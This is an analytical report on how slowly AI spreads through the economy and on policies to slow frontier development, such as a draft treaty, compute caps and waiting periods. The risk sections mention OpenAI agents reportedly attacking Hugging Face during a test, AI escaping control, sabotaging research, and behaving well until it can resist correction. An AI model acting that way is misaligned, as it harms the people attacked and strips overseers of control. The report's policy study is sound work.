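Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), warns against confusing deployment with diffusion. OpenAI can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once. But almost a year after it released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

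These figures are old by the standards of AI, and the first also shows how quickly a barrier can disappear. After GPT-5 began switching thinking on automatically, the use of thinking models rose dramatically, even though users hadn't changed their habits or learned anything new.

### Forty years to electrify the factory

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920 and more than three-quarters by the end of the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification a standard example of slow diffusion in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had raised productivity so little.

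In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. At first many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which gained them little. The big gains came after each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. In the lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said this arrangement took 40 years to develop and also required new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws. He expects something similar with AI, and thinks companies that treat AI agents as drop-in replacements for workers are repeating the factory owners' mistake.

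The comparison with electrification probably exaggerates the delay. Factory owners had working steam engines and buildings designed around them, so it often made sense to wait until these wore out before switching to electric motors. An office that adopts AI can keep its building and computers, and can use the AI to help plan the reorganisation.

Still, experts have overestimated how quickly AI would change things before. About a decade ago, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would nearly disappear within five years. Radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically, and there are more of them now than there were then.

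### More code, but not much more software

We would expect AI to spread fastest in software, because programmers understand the tools and can install them in minutes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who began using AI tools with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all the tools, including agents that work alone.

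| Stage of the work | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times, or up 180% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for others to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times, or up 50% |
| Releases | 1.3 times, or up 30% |

More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

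Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for people to review the code and decide when to release it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a rough illustration, suppose code and human review matter equally at the start, and let *c* and *h* be the amounts of each relative to their starting levels. Finished output is then (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3). If the amount of review stays the same, twice as much code raises output by 21%, ten times as much raises it by 26%, and any code beyond that adds almost nothing.

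Results from inside companies are similar. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and found that AI agents increased lines of code by 30% but did not significantly increase finished work. Their data rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed revision. The firms' total employment did not change measurably, so at least up to March 2026 the effects on jobs were as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

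### How a company removes a bottleneck

Demirer expects better AI to ease these bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, and one company has shown how that can happen. In June 2025, its technology chief told engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within twelve months. They did so in ten months, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI, and their output kept rising as they used it more. The gain was largest in newer projects and barely visible in the oldest ones.

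Each human reviewer had about twice as many changes to check and couldn't keep up. Within months, automated review covered more of the code than people did, and more and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise. This company paid for unlimited AI use, so most others would probably take longer, but ten months is very short compared with the time factories took to electrify.

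Some programmers want to drop human review entirely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Programmers' attachment to AI has made its effects harder to measure. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, a result that sceptics cited widely. When METR tried a new version with later tools, many developers refused to take part because it required doing some tasks without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) therefore consider the new data unreliable and likely to understate the benefit of AI.

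There is good evidence of a large gap between what AI can write and what companies finish. That evidence gives much weaker support to the claim that the gap will last for decades, because companies can close part of it by trusting AI with more of the work. Doing so might be a mistake, but a company in a race has a strong reason to try it.

### How the argument changed in 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and said this was not central to their argument. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In the July 2026 lecture, Narayanan said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

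Even then, he does not expect sudden effects on the whole economy. An AI that builds its successor might improve quickly at tasks a computer can check, such as making programs run faster, without becoming creative or reliable. If it did become superhuman and design a cancer drug, clinical trials could still take 10 to 15 years. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes faster improvement in models from wider effects, which depend on adoption.

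Low reliability is one reason for the delay. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and always succeeds at the same ones, a firm can hand those over, but if its failures are unpredictable, someone has to check everything it does.

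Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) most recently restated their argument on 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace, but they accept that slowing things down "can buy valuable time". They also want to make institutions faster, and ask, for instance, whether computer simulation could speed up drug testing. Faster institutions would bring the benefits of AI sooner, but would also remove some of the delay that their argument relies on.

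In their first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This is useful evidence, but stronger models have come out since, and an AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to write a good paper alone. Opinion is moving too. In July Narayanan used a quip by Dwarkesh Patel to illustrate how far AI's creativity lagged behind people's. By November AI's progress in mathematics had helped to persuade Patel to bring his own forecasts forward. (Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so Narayanan's distinction may survive this.)

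### Dangers that need no wide adoption

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a very small number of people using AI may create the worst dangers. *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement to different views of where progress happens. In the scenario *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in its laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers need constant feedback from real use, so slow adoption also slows invention.

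A laboratory might get enough of that feedback from its own staff, who adopt AI faster than almost anyone, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (May 2026) that people might soon build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor.

Human review is a weaker brake in AI research too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found less human review where there were more signs of automation. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. For AI-written changes in general, though, the review rate was only about eight percentage points lower, and this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each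 contributor equal weight.

The break-in at Hugging Face counts directly against the claim that AI does harm only when people deploy it, because OpenAI's agents attacked the company during a test, before any customer was involved. If a test with internet access is a kind of deployment, then deployment no longer takes decades, or even days.

A few people can also misuse AI before most others adopt it. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations run. One attacker can exploit it the same day. If half of the organisations still exposed install the fix each month, 1,250 will remain exposed after three months. Slow adoption makes this worse by delaying new protections. For this reason, *ai is not normal technology* argues against slowing down defensive uses of AI. It adds that AI's effects may be gradual at first and speed up later.

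| Danger | Who has to use AI first | Does slow adoption give more time? |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses across the economy | Most employers | Yes, perhaps decades |
| Harm from faulty AI in hospitals, courts or banks | Many organisations | Yes, if they notice and report the faults |
| Gradual dependence on AI that people no longer understand | Many firms and governments | Yes, but it becomes harder to reverse |
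| Cyberattacks or biological weapons | A few attackers | No, and slow defenders lose time |
| AI escaping its developer's control | One laboratory | No |
| Runaway self-improvement | One laboratory | Only indirectly |

The indirect effect in the last row is financial. If customers adopt AI slowly, AI companies earn less and may have to buy fewer chips. But investors have been funding them because they expect growth, so the companies can keep spending for some time before sales catch up.

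Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety doesn't depend on slow adoption. They think people can control AI from outside even if its aims are wrong, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents that nobody prevented. They point out that someone can accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument. That seems the most reasonable position after the July break-in. Better controls might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but controlling AI was harder than it looked in 2025.

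### Chips, power and experiments

Physical limits are a separate source of delay, because they hold back even people who want to move fast. A new chip factory takes years to build, and a large data centre may wait years for a connection to the electricity grid. These limits slow the growth of computing for everyone, but not equally. When chips are scarce, a frontier developer can outbid smaller firms, or move its own chips from serving customers to research. A shortage is therefore likely to delay wide use of AI before it stops work at the frontier.

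It can still slow that work. Suppose a new model takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI makes all of the research ten times as fast, the total falls from twelve months to just under four. But if half of the research time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, only the other half speeds up, and the total is still about eight months. Ege Erdil doubts that an intelligence explosion will come early because of this kind of limit. It is uncertain how much the limit slows research, since it has not yet stopped the acceleration at Anthropic, and researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

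Physical limits are much stricter for robots. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* lists obstacles including the cost of the machines, safety certification, maintenance and fitting them into each site. In 2024 the world's factories had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, nearly all of them conventional machines without general AI models. After more flexible robots are installed, however, a company could give them new abilities through a software update faster than each industry's regulators could respond. Society could use the years it takes to install these robots to prepare rules.

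## What could shorten the response or lengthen the time?

Slow adoption gives little protection against dangers that begin inside a laboratory. To address those dangers in time, people would have to respond faster, slow AI down, or both. Most ideas for responding faster involve doing work now that would otherwise start after a crisis. Most ideas for slowing AI down would limit how companies use their newest models and their chips.

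### A treaty drafted in advance

The test ban negotiators had years of groundwork behind them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have tried to do similar groundwork for AI. In November 2025 they published in full a proposed treaty that could hold off superintelligence for decades.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and bring in other countries, using sanctions if necessary. The main limits are on training, which Scher and colleagues measure by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

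| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | No training allowed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train another model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing it takes to produce a dangerous model.

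Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise AI could keep improving within the limit. If better methods halved the computing needed for training every year, three years from now a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, twice what R1 used.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty has serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and it would hurt the AI industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak secrets, and the new powers could help an authoritarian government, though Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse in this respect. The treaty would also let members disrupt a forbidden project as a last resort, which could start a war if the project belonged to a powerful state.

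The proposed treaty would take effect in stages, moving from today's arrangements to the full limits. This could save time, because governments could start locating chips before they agreed on what to forbid. A small Executive Council should also make the rules quicker to change, because fewer parties could veto a change.

Nobody has measured how much time a draft saves. Inspection agreements took by far the longest in Guest's sample, so preparation would probably help most with those. But a draft can't give governments a shared aim. Governments began writing a pandemic treaty in 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading, but they disagreed about what it should do and didn't adopt a text until 2025. That text left each government in control of its own health policy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and that new ways of developing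 AI could make the treaty less effective.

A more modest reason to prepare comes from *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, where Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI down eventually, and to use a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one.

### What inspectors could check

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) explained which parts of an early version of the treaty inspectors could verify. Large data centres are easy to find, because companies announce them and they use as much electricity as a town. New chips should be easy to track too, since about three factories make the key component of nearly all of them.

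Chips already at small sites are harder to find. The treaty would cover anyone with more than about eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Eight cost $200,000 to $300,000 in total. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, eight would take about four years to reach the upper limit, so a few hidden chips would not matter much. A data centre with 50,000 would take less than six hours, so inspectors would need to know what the chips in a large data centre were doing, as well as where they were.

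Researchers are still working out how to check this. Chips could report on their own work, but a government that owns them might have the skill to tamper with them. Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder the training of large models, which requires chips to exchange a lot of data, without affecting ordinary use, since chips used to answer customers' questions exchange very little.

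Another method is to rerun a sample of a company's computing jobs and check whether the results match what the company reported. If 5% of the reported jobs were false, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. This method would not catch work on chips the company had never declared.

Scher considers the research ban a weak point, because it is hard to verify. The treaty relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers for this.

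### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could shorten the recognition lag. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to give evaluators roughly the access of an employee. The evaluators would judge whether the company's safety measures were good enough and check that it was following them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

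On-site evaluators might save months. An evaluator at OpenAI could have passed on the safety warnings that the company's executives reportedly dismissed before the summer's break-ins. Evaluators would also shorten the implementation lag if a limit were imposed later, because the inspectors would already know the company's systems.

All this depends on whom the evaluators are allowed to tell. Anthropic had most of METR's best evidence removed from the public report. Evaluators could instead report such evidence privately to a government agency, but the agency would need the power to act on it.

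### Deciding in advance what will trigger action

A company or government can also decide now what it will do if a test gives a certain result, so that most of the decision lag passes before the problem arrives. Many AI companies already have scaling policies, which set out the precautions they will take when their models reach certain abilities. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* considers how these policies could cover the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Amodei wants the law to set capability thresholds too, and to block models that cross them without matching improvements in safety and security.

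The trigger has to come well before the danger, because the response still takes time to work. Suppose people chose METR's time horizon as the measure, and the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. It would roughly triple in six months and grow tenfold in a year. The trigger would then have to be set at about a third of the level people feared if the response took six months, or about a tenth if it took a year.

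A trigger also needs a measurement that people can't easily dispute. Suppose companies had promised to slow down once AI doubled the pace of their research. METR's estimates for Anthropic were above or below that threshold, depending on the assumptions. The company could therefore have argued that it had not reached the trigger, while critics argued that it had passed it long before.

Judging safety is harder still. Lifland thinks governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects their judgments to be disputed because the science of assessing risk is so immature. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that regulators could eventually set a maximum level of risk, such as an existential risk below 1% a month. Even that limit would allow a risk of about 11% over a year and 30% over three years.

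### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

A company can use a new model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends. Under a speed limit that Amodei wants made law, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

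Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment and does not apply to safety and security work. Amodei said the company might lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. A legal wait would depend on Congress, where AI legislation has largely stalled. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

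annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a rule might operate. A company would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of the model it wanted to use. This would start the clock without giving the model away. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety tests. They could go on training it, and in an emergency the auditor could release one version early, for example to fight a harmful model that was already loose.

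The wait would also give staff time to find out whether a model was trustworthy before it influenced the next one. Lifland and colleagues are especially worried about AI sabotaging research or shaping its successor to share its own aims. They suggest a much longer wait, perhaps nine months.

### How much time would a wait gain?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), that once AI can improve itself, six more generations of Claude bring it to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. On this simple estimate, waiting 14 days for each generation would gain 84 days. By the same method, waits of 60 and 90 days would gain 360 and 540 days.

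This assumes that nothing advances during the wait, which Häggström calls optimistic. Researchers would keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it is delayed by only 20 days. Six such waits would delay it by 120 days instead of 360.

Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar result in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The table shows the days gained for each of the three methods.

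| Length of each wait | No progress during six waits | Each model speeds research 1.5 times | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 | 28 | 37 |
| 60 days | 360 | 120 | 126 |
| 90 days | 540 | 180 | – |

The factor of 1.5 is invented, so the last two columns agree partly by luck. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the company waits after every improvement to its models. Lifland used the same model as Gould and Bostock, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

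Either way, the wait would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Häggström thinks six may be a gross overestimate of the number of generations remaining. If only three remain, all the figures in the first two columns halve. He also wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals do not.

However, a wait would slow research more if models began to arrive faster. If new models were arriving every 30 days when a 90-day rule took effect, researchers would have to go back to a model about three generations old. With the same factor of 1.5, they would work at about 30% of full speed. A wait is therefore better suited to preventing a runaway acceleration than to slowing research today.

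### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's other step is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Amodei said the company would extend the delay beyond January if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

Lifland's group estimates that the delay gains only a few days. But Anthropic also used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh reports that over 100 more technical staff are moving to safety and security work, including some of the most senior people who had been making models more capable. These changes might reduce the danger more than a few days' delay would. It is hard to say how much, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how serious the 18,000 problems were.

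### Limiting computing power

Researchers need chips to run experiments, so governments or companies could slow AI by limiting how many chips go to research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that no company should spend more than 15% of its computing on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They doubt a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting.

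In one example, a company spends 64% of its computing on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. If it cut the share for improving models to 19%, it could raise the share for customers to 51%. The company's chips would keep earning money, which makes a cap easier to accept than a halt. But customers would have to want more than twice as much AI, and slow adoption might prevent that.

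The company would keep a record of every job its chips ran, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) list ways to cheat, such as using another firm's chips or labelling capability research as something else. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

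Waiting periods need this kind of accounting too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could use unmonitored chips to break almost any such rule. Companies could therefore set up the accounting before anyone chooses a limit, which would shorten the implementation lag whichever limit is chosen.

A cap on AI R&D compute would slow research immediately, while a deployment lag would do more later. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, but would otherwise support whichever is politically easier. A crude halt could come even sooner. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already stop American companies from improving their models, with almost no preparation, by ordering them to spend all their computing on serving customers.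 Preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective.

### Progress stored up during a pause

A pause may delay AI by much less than its own length, because research can continue during it. Suppose governments ban the training of large models for a year, while research into better methods continues at 80% of its old speed. The next model arrives a year late. But when the ban ends, companies can use almost ten months' worth of new ideas at once, so later models arrive only about two and a half months late. AI would also improve in one leap, with no intermediate systems to learn from. Leicht calls halting AI and then resuming from a worse position a "blunder".

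This is a good objection to pausing training alone. Anthropic's training delay is a small example. Because of this objection, annawang would delay the use of a new model rather than its training.

The objection is weaker against limits on research. The draft treaty restricts research as well as training, and a cap on research computing slows the development of ideas that companies would otherwise store up. Some progress is also hard to store because researchers learn from the results of training large models. Governments could reduce the leap further by lifting a limit gradually. Lifland and colleagues propose adjusting computing limits according to how capable models are, so regulators could tighten them again if AI began to advance suddenly.

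### Would rivals catch up?

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that American companies can slow down without losing their main advantage, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company may have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this would make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast.

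With these figures, a 15% cap would set the United States back less than people might expect. The American company's research computing would equal about 53% of its Chinese rival's total computing (3.5 × 15%). If the rival used 64% of its computing for research, like the company in Larsen and Dean's example, the American company would have about a fifth less research computing than its rival. A cap of about 18% would make them equal. The American lead might therefore shrink slowly under a cap, but it would not disappear in six months, as it might under a complete halt.

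Slower American progress would probably slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if China can take it overnight by stealing a model, and that going slower would give American companies time to improve their security. Going slower might not even delay them much, since forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

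This is a fairly strong reply to the claim that any slowdown lets China win the race. But it depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China, and on China not pooling its chips in one project. An American company that slowed down alone would also still have to worry about its American rivals, which have plenty of chips.

### How political will determines the time gained

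In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sorts plans by how much political will they need and gives very different amounts of time for safety work at each level.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
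| D | A small team inside a company | No agreed delay, and only limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgments, but the order of the plans is easy to believe because the time gained depends so heavily on who is willing to act. Plan A might gain enough time to solve hard research problems, and Plan C enough to finish work that was already going well. Anthropic's steps of November 2026 fall short even of Plan C, since they are estimated to cause a delay of weeks.

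Greenblatt nevertheless recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which makes AI companies' staff and leaders very important. (Alexander's fallback, also called Plan C, involves several companies.)

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes Plan C, which is for a leading company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. The company would normally keep developing its AI until it was capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research, then pause and use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. It would keep some of the lead so that the AI could proceed carefully afterwards.

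A company might wait to pause because more capable AI can do more of the safety work. A six-month pause produces a year's worth of research if AI doubles the pace of that work, and five years' worth if AI makes it ten times as fast. But by waiting, the company has to build a more dangerous AI before it pauses, then rely on that AI's help before knowing whether to trust it. A company with a longer lead could pause earlier and still have time to pause again.

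According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, even with a responsible company in the lead. It also predicts that real companies will do something much less reasonable, and will probably continue past the point where they should have paused.

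## When is slow response a reason to act before the evidence is in?

Limits on AI have immediate drawbacks, while the danger they are meant to prevent is uncertain. Waiting for better evidence before acting may spare people unnecessary limits, but a correction that starts late may fail. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how to weigh these two considerations.

### The value of keeping a choice open

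Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a government should decide whether to develop land when it does not yet know what the land is worth in its natural state. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a dam is worth 60 and would permanently flood a valley. The wild valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or nothing. A government that ignored the chance to learn more would value the wild valley at 50, so it would build the dam. But if it expects to learn the valley's worth in ten years, it can wait until then and build only if the valley is worth nothing. That plan is worth 80 on average, minus the benefits lost by going ten years without the dam.

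Economists call the extra 30 quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information people gain by putting off an irreversible step. If the government could drain the valley and restore it for free, waiting would not have this value, because the government could build now and change its mind later.

This argument can support caution about new technology, but it can also support doing nothing about a danger, because precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, whose owners can't get their money back if they turn out not to need it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how the wilderness argument relates to a similar one about firms, which can gain by delaying an investment they couldn't undo.

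Releasing an AI model and regulating AI can both be hard to undo. Nobody can recall a model's weights after a company publishes them, but a strict treaty might also be hard to repeal once an inspectorate and several governments are committed to keeping it. Since irreversibility can be an argument against either step, the decision depends on comparing what people would lose by taking each one too soon or too late.

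### A two-period example

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a danger has a 20% chance of being real and would cost 100. Preventive action costs 10 and always works if people take it now. If people wait, they will learn whether the danger is real and act only if it is, but late action works only with probability *q*.

Acting now means a loss of 10 whether or not the danger is real. Waiting leads to no loss in the 80% of cases where the danger is not real. In the other 20%, people lose 10 by acting late and have a 1 − *q* chance of losing another 100. The average loss from waiting is therefore 0.2 × (10 + 100(1 − *q*)), or 2 + 20(1 − *q*).

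| Chance that late action works (*q*) | Average cost of waiting | Average cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 6 | 10 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 14 | 10 |
| 20% | 18 | 10 |

Acting now is better only if *q* is below 60%. If late action is nearly as good as early action, waiting makes sense, even though the danger would cost ten times as much as preventing it.

The result also depends on whether people can get any of their money back. Suppose they could recover 6 of the 10 if the danger turned out not to be real. Acting now would then cost 5.2 on average and would be better whenever *q* was below 84%. This is a good reason to begin with measures that are easy to undo, such as a waiting period for new models.

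### How inertia changes the answer

Inertia lowers *q*, because a slow correction that starts late is less likely to finish in time. But a slow response is not always a reason to start early. Suppose the point of no return is 12 years away and the evidence will arrive in three. A four-year correction can start after the evidence arrives and still finish with five years to spare. A ten-year correction has to start before the evidence arrives. A 15-year correction will be late even if it starts today, so hurrying won't help it meet the deadline. Only corrections that take between nine and 12 years need an early start to finish in time.

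In practice, early action can fail too. If its chance of success is *e* and the costs are the same as before, acting now is better when *e* is more than 40 percentage points higher than *q*. In the example near the start of this report, waiting two years lowered the chance of being in time by only 26 points, from 64% to 38%. Waiting is therefore better, with an average cost of 14.4 compared with 17.2 for acting now. But if the danger would cost 200 instead of 100, acting now is better, with an average cost of 24.4 compared with 26.8 for waiting.

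In general, if the danger has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and action costs *c*, acting now is better when *e* − *q*, the amount by which delay lowers the chance of success, is greater than *c*(1 − *p*)/(*pL*). The table shows this threshold in percentage points.

| Chance that the danger is real | Danger costs 10 times as much as action | Danger costs 100 times as much as action |
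|---|---|---|
| 5% | Waiting is always better | 19 points |
| 20% | 40 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 1 point |

This explains much of the disagreement over AI. Someone who thinks that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that we would lose little by comparison if we slowed it down, should act now even if waiting would hardly reduce the chance of success. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and thinks we would lose a great deal from a slowdown should wait, even if the two agree completely about how long a correction takes.

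The example assumes that people will know the truth by the end of the wait. If they learned nothing, they would face the same choice with a lower chance of success, and would have gained only by putting off the expense of acting. This could happen with an AI that behaved well until it was able to resist correction. "Wait for the evidence" is therefore much better advice when somebody can say what the evidence would be and when it should arrive, and better still if somebody is funding the tests.

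### The climate debate of the 1990s

Climate economists argued over this question with formal models. In 1992 governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, without agreeing what that level was. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, took the world economy into account in working out new paths to several possible levels. On these paths, emissions stayed close to business as usual for the first decades and fell steeply later. Many readers took this as support for doing little at first.

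The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, lists four drivers of such results when the target is known: technical change, the turnover of equipment and the inertia of the energy system, discounting, and the carbon cycle. All four can favour delay. Cleaner technology gets cheaper, and owners can wait for old power stations to wear out instead of scrapping them. At a 5% return, about $23 invested today will pay a $100 bill in 30 years. Oceans and forests have more time to absorb carbon dioxide that people emit early.

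Inertia appears in this list as a reason to wait, because a rapid early change would waste equipment that still works. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade replied in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement* (1997) that inertia can also be a reason to start, because people who wait and then discover that they need a strict limit will have to change even faster.

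In the model, the cost of cutting emissions in a given year is proportional to *x*² + *D*²*A*², where *x* is the size of the cut, *A* is its increase from the year before, and *D* measures inertia in years. When *D* is 50, increasing the cut by one percentage point in a year costs as much, that year, as maintaining a 50% cut. Because *A* is squared, making the same change in half the time doubles the total cost of the transition.

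Earlier models used an inertia of about 20 years, roughly the time it takes to replace cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues also tried 50 years, because buildings and roads last longer and new energy sources had taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to 50% of their potential. They assumed that technical progress cut costs by 1% a year.

They then compared a known ceiling on carbon dioxide with an unknown one. In the unknown case, the ceiling was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, and people would find out which in 2020. The level in 1990 was 354 parts per million. The table shows the cheapest cut in emissions for 2020, compared with a future without climate policy.

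| Inertia and discount rate | Ceiling known to be 450 | Ceiling known to be 550 | Ceiling unknown until 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years, 3% | 24% | 7% | 14% |
| 50 years, 5% | 20% | 4% | 11% |
| 20 years, 3% | 23% | 5% | 12% |
| 20 years, 5% | 19% | 3% | 9% |

People who don't know whether the ceiling is 450, 550 or 650 should cut at least twice as much as people who know it is 550, the average of the three. If they cut too little and the ceiling turns out to be 450, the later rush will cost more than they would waste by cutting too much for a ceiling of 650.

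Uncertainty about the ceiling raised the best early cut by six or seven points, while the higher inertia raised it by only two. Inertia had a much larger effect on the cost of delay. With a ceiling of 450, starting in 2020 instead of 1997 added 25% to 32% to the total cost when inertia was 20 years, and 70% to 72% when it was 50 years. With a ceiling of 550, which leaves much more time, the same delay added at most 10%.

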